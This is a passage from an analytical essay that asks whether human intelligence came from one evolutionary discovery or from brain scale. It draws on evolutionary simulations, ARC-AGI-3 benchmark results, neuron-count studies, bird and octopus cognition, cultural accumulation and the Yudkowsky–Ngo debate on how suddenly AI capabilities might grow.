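| New goal | Contests won by populations with changing goals |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar parts in a new combination | About 75% for circuits, 68% for RNA |
| One unfamiliar part, with the rest unchanged | About 70% for circuits; in separate tests, RNA adapted no faster |
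| A random goal for circuits | About 50% |

Evolving under changing goals prepared the circuits for new goals, but only for those with the same structure as past ones. The circuits also lost this flexibility within a few tens of generations once the goal stopped changing and each extra gate slightly reduced fitness.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for the conditions under which evolution would find the structure of a whole class of body patterns from a few examples. Their simulated organisms had a gene network that turned an embryo's starting pattern into an adult. The adult resembled an insect with four features, such as antennae and forewings, and each feature could take either of two useful forms. The researchers defined a class of eight body patterns with this structure and selected for only three of them, in turn. They then checked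 which patterns the evolved network tended to produce from random starting points.

The results depended heavily on how often the target switched. When it switched every two generations, the network produced a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it switched every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three patterns it had never been selected for. The network did not produce all eight patterns at any switching rate.

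The remaining problem was overfitting. The populations first improved on both the old and the unseen patterns, then kept improving on the old ones while getting worse on the unseen ones. Random noise in the targets slowed this but didn't prevent it. A penalty on strong connections, the same idea as the weight decay that Kim and colleagues used on language models, stopped the decline but left performance imperfect. A fixed penalty for every connection worked best, because it removed connections whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. The networks then produced all eight patterns after selection for only three. If the penalty was too high, they learned nothing useful.

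These results fit poorly with Frank's view. A network that can connect every trait to every other already had at least four times as many adjustable connections as the three targets had values, and it still overfitted. It also got worse with time, as Frank expects at first, but it didn't show the second improvement he predicts for old circuits within about 9 million generations. He could reply that these networks were tiny and that the benefits of size appear only in much larger ones. Kim and colleagues' results with language models fall in between, since larger models did better only after the researchers strengthened weight decay.

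A penalty on connections helped in one study while a penalty on gates did harm in the other, probably because Kouvaris and colleagues, who penalised connections, kept changing the targets. When several goals take turns, the penalty favours designs that capture what the goals have in common. When only one goal remains, it favours designs that drop everything that goal doesn't need, including the parts that made it easy to switch. A small genome would then favour general rules only as long as the environment stayed varied.

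In both studies, the researchers decided in advance which structure the old and new goals would share, which nobody can do for human evolution. The simulations make our ability to learn algebra less surprising if algebra is a new combination of tasks our ancestors faced, but they give no reason to expect that ability if algebra is more like a random goal. The simulated populations also achieved new goals through further mutations or patterns already latent in their development, whereas a child learns algebra without any change to its genome.

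### A task withheld from evolution

Miconi's experiment is closer to the child's situation, because the evolved networks have to learn a new task within their own lifetimes. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), he arranged three levels of learning:

1. In each trial, the network sees two signals, one after the other, and gives a yes-or-no answer. Each signal is either on or off, so the network has to remember the first one until the second arrives.
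2. Over a lifetime of 400 trials, the network learns which answers are right for its task. After each answer, a reward signal changes the strength of its connections.
3. Between lifetimes, evolution changes the genome. This sets how strong each connection is at birth and how easily it changes with experience.

The networks had 70 neurons and evolved over 1,000 generations of 1,000 individuals, or a million lifetimes. Selection scored each individual on its last 100 trials, so it favored networks that had learned their task by the end of their lifetimes. The task changed at random from one generation to the next, so a network with one answer built in would usually have failed.

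There are 16 possible tasks of this kind, since there are four combinations of signals and the correct answer to each can be yes or no. Miconi withheld the task of judging whether the two signals were the same. He also withheld its opposite, judging whether they were different, because a network evolved on that task could have solved the first by reversing its answers. This left 14 tasks for evolution.

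That was a demanding choice because the meaning of each signal in "same or different" depends on the other, so the task can't be solved by weighting each signal, adding the results and checking whether the total passes a threshold. That method can solve each of the other 14 tasks. Six of those were trivial, since two had the same answer every time and four depended on only one signal.

Before evolution, networks with random connections learned almost nothing about the withheld task in 400 trials, even though the reward signal was changing their connections. After evolution, they started near chance on the task and learned it over their lifetime. Their activity also came to encode whether the signals matched, which no task in their evolutionary history had required. Other withheld tasks were easier, and the networks sometimes did better on them than on the tasks they had evolved with.

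When Miconi turned off the changes in connection strength, the networks failed to learn even the tasks used in evolution. In principle, a network with fixed connections could have tracked its rewards in its ongoing activity, as in Gwern's T-shaped maze, but these small networks didn't. So the success depended on evolution working with networks that could learn during a lifetime.

This is the clearest demonstration here that selection on some tasks can produce a network that learns another, but the tasks were similar. All 16 used the same two signals, timing and kind of answer. Miconi also chose the basic rule by which reward changes a connection, and evolution could only adjust how strongly each connection followed it. Each individual learned one task and was then reset, so the experiment didn't test whether a network could build on earlier learning. Miconi notes that the design could include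 richer signals and longer lives with several tasks.

### Unfamiliar games

Current AI models have trained on far more than 14 tasks, and researchers can test them on games invented for the purpose. The best-known such test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its turn-based video games come with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Earlier versions used static puzzles with worked examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, so that models can't memorise them.

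The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no training in the games solved all 135 of them, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation raised the top launch score to 0.5 per cent in an April revision. Not everyone can necessarily solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and the foundation used the second-best of them as its human standard.

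The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human standard scores only 1 per cent for that level. The foundation also planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions. Under that limit, any completed level earns at least 4 per cent, so an overall score of 0.5 per cent means that the model failed at least seven-eighths of the levels, after weighting.

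Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's new model. A model would get about that score by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human standard, or by matching the standard on 63 per cent of the levels and failing the rest.

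All of these scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In this harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. With a different harness, which preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two came from different harnesses. Sol's score had also risen to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of cutting it off.

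The standard harness is better for comparing one model with another, but the result with preserved reasoning is relevant to comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. That result suggests that much of the models' difficulty came from losing track of what they had worked out. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, but rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark. An early test shows why he excludes them, since Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

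It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the games still are to newer models. The exact games used for scoring are unpublished, but the format has been public since the launch, and companies can build thousands of similar puzzles for practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's result with its score on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

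If practice on similar puzzles explains most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, models resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice, and the benchmark has measured success on games with a structure they already knew. But practice that carries over to unseen games is still a form of generalisation, the same form that Parter and colleagues found in their circuits. People also come to the games prepared, since many have played video games and all have spent years watching objects move. The rapid rise still counts against the idea that models of this general kind can't work out the rules of a new game from a few minutes of play.

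A stronger test would use games with rules not found in any existing genre, and would report how much related practice each model had received. Even that would leave out most of what happens when a person learns algebra, because a pupil builds on earlier lessons for years, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game is short enough for a model to keep what it learns in its context. To test whether a model can build on earlier lessons, researchers would have to give it a long sequence of new subjects, each depending on the last, and compare the amount of instruction it needed with what a pupil needs.

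## What the history of brains says about a single discovery

People spend years building on what they have learned, then pass the results on to their children, who take them further. No other known animal does this nearly as much. If one change in our ancestors' brains made it possible, an engineer who found the equivalent for computers might need little else. If it took many changes, engineers may have to find an equivalent for each. If our ancestors' brains mostly gained more of the tissue they already had, bigger neural networks may be enough.

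Each possibility should have left different traces in skulls, genes and living animals.

| | One discovery | Many separate parts | Mostly size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other animals | A wide gap between those that have it and those that don't | A patchwork, with each species good at different things | Ability rises with the number of neurons |
| Human brains | Some circuit or learning rule that apes lack | Many small differences from ape brains | Much the same tissue, but more of it |
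| Timing | A sudden gain | Gains at many different dates | Ability grows along with the brain |

More than one of these could be true. A new kind of circuit might help only in a large brain, or it might have made a large brain worth having.

### Three million years of growth

Nervous systems are more than 500 million years old. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, told Patel in December 2025 that simple learning from reward goes back at least to the early vertebrates (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago.

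The large increase in brain size in our own line came much later. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the earliest hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, had brains of about 350 millilitres. Our own species averaged 1,499 millilitres at its peak in the late Old Stone Age. Most of the increase took place in the past 3 million years. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brains grew in that time from about 450 millilitres in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in Neanderthals and modern humans. So hominin brains roughly tripled in less than 1 per cent of the time that nervous systems have existed.

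A single discovery might have made brain size jump when a new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, looked for such jumps in 285 skulls. A fossil's date, species and body weight are often uncertain, so they built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees. After allowing for body size, they found that brains grew over time within species. The number of times a lineage had split into new species didn't help predict brain size. Brains grew slowly in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later ones, and fastest in Neanderthals.

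*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that brain growth was smooth. It describes long periods in which brain size hardly changed, sometimes across all of Africa, Europe and Asia. The question is hard to settle partly because a trend within a species depends on which skulls we assign to that species. Püschel and colleagues varied those assignments, but with 285 skulls spread over millions of years, the pattern will remain open to dispute.

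Our ancestors' brains grew from 450 to 1,400 millilitres in 3 million years, or about 120,000 generations, an average increase of only about 0.001 per cent per generation. Adults today commonly differ in brain volume by 10 per cent, which is 10,000 times as much. Every generation therefore had plenty of variation for selection to act on. If larger brains had been a clear advantage throughout, brain volume could have tripled far sooner, so something must have offset the benefits for most of that time.

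Skulls can't rule out a discovery in how the brain was wired, because wiring leaves almost no trace in a fossil. *Homo floresiensis* is also hard to explain if intelligence depends only on brain size. It lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 millilitres, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* attributes sophisticated tools to it.

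### Counting neurons

A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, so mass alone is a poor guide to intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. Her laboratory turns brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float, then works out how many came from neurons. This method gives a count of 86 billion neurons for an average human brain. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

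Different groups of mammals pack neurons differently, according to a review in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Among rodents, brain mass grows roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>1.5</sup>, where *N* is the number of neurons, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. Among primates, mass grows roughly in proportion to *N* itself. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy.

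The scaling rule matters a good deal at human size. Our brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and nearly four times the mass. If the chimpanzee's brain had grown to our number of neurons by the rodent rule, it would weigh more than 2 kilograms.

The human brain fits the primate pattern in other ways too. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, points out that our cortex, the folded outer layer usually associated with thinking, makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, a similar share to that in most mammals. Even the prefrontal cortex, often credited with planning and self-control, looks ordinary by this measure. According to *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, it has about 8 per cent of our cortical neurons, roughly the same share as the comparable areas in a mouse. Herculano-Houzel concludes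 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that our abilities come mainly from its very large number of neurons.

The elephant is a test of this claim. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the elephant's brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. So the elephant fits the claim if only cortical neurons count. That restriction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if researchers had chosen it before they knew the elephant's total.

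The human figure is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages for the cortex range from 10 to 21 billion neurons, with twofold differences between individuals. People don't seem to differ from each other in intelligence nearly as much as humans differ from apes, so the number of neurons can't fully explain intelligence, even within our species.

Other researchers still think our brain is exceptional for our body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* fitted several models to hominin brains and found that those with accelerating growth did best. Adding a steady push towards larger brains improved the results slightly, but not enough to count for much. Herculano-Houzel replies that great apes have unusually large bodies for their brains, which makes our brains look unusually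 large by comparison. Based on her sample of other primates, the human brain is within 10 per cent of the size she would expect for our bodies. She also notes that capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their size than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

I would put most weight on the comparison with other apes, which shows that our ancestors didn't need a new kind of brain tissue to get a human number of neurons. But neuron counts don't measure how neurons connect or learn, so our ancestors could still have needed a change in wiring to use those neurons well.

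### Intelligence in birds and octopuses

Birds make the size hypothesis harder to defend. Ravens plan ahead, crows count and use tools, and one paper is titled *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one (*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, 2025).

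Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly. *Bird brains* describes a study by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in songbirds and parrots as in primate brains of the same mass, with more of them in the forebrain. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* adds that some crows and their relatives have as many neurons as some primates in the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals.

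But even with tightly packed neurons, birds have far fewer than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee has about 70 million neurons per gram of brain. At twice that density, a 10-gram bird brain would have 1.4 billion neurons, a twentieth of the chimpanzee's total. Either birds get more out of each neuron, or the tests on which they match apes don't require most of what an ape's brain can do.

The mammalian neocortex has six layers, whereas much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of neurons. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the connections in these clusters resembled those in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the clusters and the neocortex grow from different regions, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

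Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have circuits in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers marked neurons as they formed in chick embryos and traced where they ended up. In one of the chick's main circuits, the receiving neurons form first. In mice, other neurons form before them, and the neurons that combine signals form last. Because the circuits form in a different order and grow from different parts of the embryo, the researchers concluded that they evolved separately and ended up working in a similar way.

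In the second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues compared the cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles, but their excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampus, an area important for memory. In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and others found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop.

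So birds and mammals started with some of the same components, and similar circuits evolved from them twice. That counts against such a circuit being a rare accident, at least for an animal with a vertebrate brain. Specialists disagree about how much was new. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still describes how these regions match across vertebrates as a long-standing debate.

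Octopuses are a more independent case. They solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells to use as shields, yet their brain structures resemble ours only in being made of neurons. Intelligence of this kind evidently doesn't depend on one particular layout.

The abilities of crows and octopuses are good evidence that clever problem-solving can evolve more than once. But neither has built up a technology over many generations, so their abilities don't show whether the last step to humans was hard.

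### How few genes might be enough

Marblestone told Patel that very few genes account for the differences between our brains and a chimpanzee's. He compared this to programming, where the code for a network with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with six.

A bigger brain may need very little new information. Neurons come from precursor cells, which multiply by dividing in two. If every precursor went through one more round of division before producing neurons, the brain would have twice as many neurons. Going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion takes about 1.6 doublings, so fewer than two extra rounds would be enough. Real development is more complicated, because precursors in different regions stop dividing at different times, but a small change in timing could still have a large effect.

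Such a change needn't involve a new gene. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* looks at DNA that doesn't specify a protein, some of which controls when and where genes are active. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* argues that extra copies of DUF1220, a short section found in certain proteins, were a major cause of the growth in neuron numbers from monkeys to apes to humans. The evidence for such a link is weaker than it may sound, because many things changed along the line leading to humans, and any of them would appear to track brain size.

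If a few genetic changes were enough, evolution probably didn't add hundreds of new mental parts after our ancestors split from the apes. But the small number fits both of the other hypotheses, because a few mutations could either enlarge the brain or make one crucial new connection. Marblestone thinks language might have needed only a few changes to the wiring between areas for hearing, memory and social instincts.

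### Why a late arrival needn't mean a hard discovery

Intelligence could have evolved late because its benefits rarely justified the energy it used. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which *In the Light of Evolution* describes as normal for a primate brain with so many neurons. Humans have 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees. If every neuron uses an equal share of the brain's 20 watts, those extra neurons use about 13 watts, or some 280 kilocalories a day. For an animal that often goes hungry, the extra intelligence is worthwhile only if it brings in a lot of extra food.

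*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that limited energy still keeps other apes from growing larger brains, and that our ancestors overcame this limit. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain growth and metabolism as parts of cycles that reinforce each other. On this view, the hard part may have been the food supply, a problem AI engineers don't need to solve in the same form.

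A brain that learns most of what it knows takes years to become useful. Parents have to feed and protect the child in the meantime, and the child may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Instinct works from birth, so it often suits short-lived animals better.

Some abilities are also useless until others in the species have them, as Byrnes argued about sharing ideas. Suppose that a talent for teaching and learning lowers its owner's number of offspring by 1 per cent, but raises it by 10 per cent multiplied by the share of companions who also have the talent. The talent is a net benefit only when more than a tenth of companions have it. A single mutant in a large group would do worse than its neighbours, and its descendants would probably die out, so an ability that is simple to build might take a very long time to evolve. A mutant living among close relatives could meet the threshold,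 because about half of its brothers and sisters would carry the same mutation.

### What culture could explain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that much of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge that communities have built up over generations. In one of his examples, which Patel summarised to Marblestone, some people eat a bean that is poisonous unless they prepare it in a long series of steps, and a mistake in any step can leave the poison in. No one person could easily work out such a method, but communities can arrive at it over generations by keeping whatever happens to work, even if nobody understands why.

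On this account a modest improvement in the ability to copy others could have had enormous effects. Imagine a group that invents one new skill per generation and passes on a fraction *f* of the skills it already has. The number of skills settles at

1 / (1 − *f*).

The group ends up with 10 skills if it passes on 90 per cent of them, and with 100 if it passes on 99 per cent. People in the second case are no more inventive and copy only 10 per cent better, but they have ten times as many skills. Someone comparing the tools from the two cases might wrongly conclude that people in the second had a completely different kind of brain.

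The timing of technology supports the cultural account. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the peak of human brain size in the late Old Stone Age and reports that brains have shrunk since. People invented farming, writing and computers after that peak, so larger brains can't have caused them, and selection has had little time to produce new mental abilities.

Culture doesn't explain everything, because chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to read novels or do algebra. Our ancestors' brains must have changed in some way that made a rich culture possible. The cultural explanation still suggests that this change was smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee's life and ours.

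Learning from elders may also help explain why brain growth sped up. Once elders had useful things to teach, children with larger brains could learn more from them, and better-taught groups could then get enough food to support larger brains. Püschel and colleagues say their results fit such feedback between brain size and culture, language or social life, but skulls alone aren't enough to determine which of these was responsible.

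### Yudkowsky's inference from hominin evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the same history to ask how much a mind gains from further cognitive investment, such as more brain tissue or better mental software. He reasoned that if each improvement had been far harder to find than the one before, natural selection would have slowed drastically between our ape-like ancestors and humans. It didn't slow down, and it produced a species with far more power over its surroundings. He concluded that returns on cognitive investment did not fall sharply over that range.

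The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues later reported fits this conclusion. But it could also have occurred if returns were falling while selection for intelligence grew stronger. They interpret their results as a sign that the strength of selection differed between species and periods, so we can't assume it was constant.

Better food may also have made brain tissue easier to fuel, in which case brains would have grown even if each extra gram brought less benefit than the last. Much of the benefit may have come from competition with other people. A hominin who could outwit its rivals would have had more children, but that advantage would have disappeared as the others became cleverer too. In this situation, selection can keep enlarging brains without the group getting much better at anything else.

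Culture complicates the other half of the inference. Yudkowsky's argument compares a modest change in brains with a huge change in what people can do, but most of the change in what people can do came after our brains had stopped growing. A person born 50,000 years ago had a brain about as large as ours but none of our technology. The argument still gives some reason to doubt that gains in intelligence stalled between apes and humans, but we can't use it to work out how much each extra bit of brain contributed.

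### One general learner, or many innate rewards

If evolution mostly enlarged a brain that already worked, it matters what made that brain work. One long-standing answer is that the cortex runs many copies of a single learning algorithm. *Conscious birds* describes most cortical tissue as rather uniform, with the same small circuits repeated across it. On this view, a patch of cortex would use the same method to learn to see from the eyes' signals as to learn to hear from the ears' signals.

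Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows what this method is. He thinks each area might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model, by contrast, learns mainly to predict the next token from earlier ones.

The cortex isn't perfectly uniform. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* divides the cortex's grey matter into two zones with different distributions of neurons. Birds also have a repeating arrangement of layers and columns, but *Conscious birds* reports it only in the areas that process the senses. If crows plan outside those areas, that arrangement can't be essential for intelligence, although the same learning rule could operate without it.

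Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is learning to do. Most neural networks learn from one simple objective. He suspects that evolution gave different parts of the brain many different objectives, which switch on at different ages and together act as a curriculum.

He relies on Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that calculates rewards. The difficulty is that evolution knew nothing about most of the things people care about. A person can feel ashamed at the thought of a famous scientist hearing them make a mistake on a podcast, and no gene can refer to podcasts. Byrnes's solution, as Marblestone explains it, works like this for a fear of spiders:

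1. An old visual system deep in the brain detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
2. Another region, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was doing just beforehand.
3. The cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of spiders, which becomes active when a spider is nearby. The predictor learns to respond to it.
4. The same concept becomes active when someone says "there's a spider on your back", so the words now set off the alarm as well.

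Evolution had to specify only the crude detector and the predictor. Learning then extended the response to situations that no ancestor ever faced. The same mechanism could attach shame or pride to entirely new ideas. It would also fit easily into a genome because, as Patel remarks, a reward function can be a single line of code, and a thousand of them would take little space.

Marblestone's evidence comes from recent catalogues of the cell types in mouse brains. The cortex has relatively few types, while the older regions underneath have thousands, many of them found in only one place. He thinks each innate reaction needs its own cells, with distinctive proteins that let them connect to the right neurons without learning. But the older regions also control breathing, body temperature and hunger, and these functions would need specialised cells even if they had nothing to do with how people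 learn. He doesn't claim to know how much of the genome specifies rewards, and nobody has yet built a network with a large set of such rewards and shown that it learns as efficiently as a child.

The first view, that the cortex runs one algorithm, is more encouraging for an engineer who hopes for one insight. If it is right, whoever discovers the algorithm could write it down, run it on a large computer and expect it to learn almost anything. If Marblestone is right, the method for connecting crude detectors to learned concepts might still be a single insight, but it would need a long list of rewards. Some, such as a taste for salt, would be useless to an AI, while others, such as curiosity or an interest in what other people are looking at, might be essential, and nobody knows which. A search could help find them, since DiscoRL has shown that a search can discover useful objectives for a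 learner.

The two views are compatible, and Byrnes holds a version of both. Marblestone leans towards thinking that the mammalian cortex could already do most of what ours does, and that new social instincts made a larger one useful to our ancestors. In that case the crucial human change was in what people wanted to learn and from whom, which fits well with Henrich's account.

### Ideas and scale in AI since 2012

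The record of what changed and when is much better for AI than for evolution. Gundlach and colleagues started from a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. If the computation used for training grew fourfold a year over the same period, roughly its recent pace, it would have grown about 4-million-fold. That would be about 22 doublings from computation and 14 from better algorithms, so algorithms would account for around two-fifths of the total doublings.

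This division is rough, and it leaves out everything since 2023, including most of the work on training models to reason. It also measures how efficiently a model reaches a given level of performance, which may miss ideas that made something possible for the first time. Still, both ideas and scale seem to matter. Marblestone finds it "kind of crazy" that language models do so well with a form of reinforcement learning he considers cruder than what researchers used on Atari games ten years earlier, and their success is a point in favour of scale.

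The larger problem is that ideas and scale can't always be separated. Much of that 22,000-fold gain seems to come from ideas that help more as computation grows. Suppose one such idea doubles efficiency for every tenfold increase in computation. After six tenfold increases, it multiplies efficiency by 64, but without them it would have had no effect, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the gain came from the idea and how much from the computers.

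The advantage of the primate way of packing neurons also grows with the size of the brain. Suppose two small brains start with the same mass and number of neurons, and one grows by the rodent rule and the other by the primate rule. When both have ten times as many neurons, the rodent brain is about three times as heavy as the primate one, and when both have a thousand times as many, it is about 30 times as heavy. In a very small animal the primate rule would have made hardly any difference, so nobody looking at early primates would have recognized it as a step towards human intelligence.

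All living primates that Herculano-Houzel has studied seem to share this rule, so it is probably tens of millions of years older than the growth of hominin brains. A discovery can therefore come long before its main effects. If evolution did make one decisive discovery about intelligence, it may have done so in an animal that didn't seem especially clever. The transformer may be a recent example of a similar delay. Researchers introduced it in 2017 to translate text, then spent years finding out what it could do at larger sizes.

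## What the comparison implies for gains in AI capability

We can't forecast AI progress just by working out what evolution discovered, because a discovery's main effects can arrive years later. People have drawn three conclusions about AI from human evolution: that people can build general AI, that they will do it soon, and that its abilities will then grow suddenly. Each conclusion depends on different evidence.

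| Conclusion | What it depends on | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build general AI | Whether a machine can reproduce what makes a brain intelligent | Billions of working brains, however lucky evolution was |
| They will build it soon | How much computation a search needs, and whether people still have to invent the learning algorithm | Hard steps and the evolution anchor leave a huge range, so current AI progress is a better guide |
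| Its abilities will grow suddenly | What changed between apes and humans, and whether AI has a similar change ahead | Brains grew slowly and technology took off much later, for reasons still in dispute |

Someone can accept the third conclusion and doubt the second. Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance, debated both with Yudkowsky in written conversations in 2021. Their discussion of what it would take to invent nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machinery, made Ngo find a sudden jump more plausible, but it also made him expect general AI to take longer.

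### Thresholds in human history and in AI

Yudkowsky expects the history of AI to contain thresholds, where a small improvement has a very large effect. Human history had at least one, which had something to do with communication or culture. He thinks people dismiss that threshold as a one-off because they imagine AI's history will be simpler, and that it seems simpler to them only because they don't know it yet.

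Ngo agrees that humans crossed a threshold but doesn't expect AI to cross the same one. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argues that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for their underlying algorithms to be likely to differ in a major way. Chimpanzees may have a fair amount of general intelligence that selection never directed towards technology. A talent for technology is much more useful to an animal that can learn techniques from others, and chimpanzees had no growing stock of techniques to learn. AI models train on human culture from the start, so Ngo doesn't expect later models to gain much from acquiring that culture.

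Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages that brains never had. Nobody can enlarge a brain or join two together, but a company can run an AI with more and more computation. Ngo pointed out that in 2021 it was hard to get better answers from a finished network by giving it more computation. Yudkowsky took this limitation as a reason to expect researchers to invent better designs before they reached general intelligence. Researchers have since removed much of the limitation, mostly by training the same kind of network to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example.

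Carl Shulman, in a comment on Ngo's statement, suggested that steady progress could produce a threshold because a mind that makes fewer errors per step can complete much longer chains of reasoning. If a job has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed at about one job in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent, the worker will succeed at 37 per cent of jobs, and at 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent of them. Someone who tested only single steps would see accuracy rise by less than one percentage point. Real workers catch some of their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt, but a similar effect could occur in programming or engineering.

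Ngo's other reason to expect gradual change was that people will do whatever AI can't. Early humans had no such help, and he argued that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been around to teach them culture. Yudkowsky agreed that people would do what AI can't, but he expects AI to have little effect on the size of the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. Until then, he thinks companies will take easy profits in lightly regulated businesses and leave housing and medicine much as they are.

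Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose an AI instantly does a share *s* of the work on a project, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. An AI that does half the work doubles the speed, one that does 90 per cent makes the project ten times as fast, and one that does 99 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast. People who fill the gaps make AI useful early, as Ngo expects. But most of the acceleration comes when there is almost nothing left for them to do, as Yudkowsky expects.

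### Mathematics, science and shallow thought

The two also disagreed about how far large language models could go. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had been trained on a very broad range of text but reasoned shallowly. He gave Amodei some credit for roughly predicting its abilities, but he doubted that GPT-3's design could match a human if it were scaled to 300 trillion parameters and trained on 10 trillion samples. He thinks science requires many shallow and medium steps and an occasional very deep one, such as finding a new way to represent a question, so a system that can't do the deep steps can't do science, however good it is at the others.

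Ngo sees a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more patterns, a network has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the network gradually builds a model of it. He admits he came to this view only after seeing the GPT models, so their success is weaker support for it than a correct prediction would have been.

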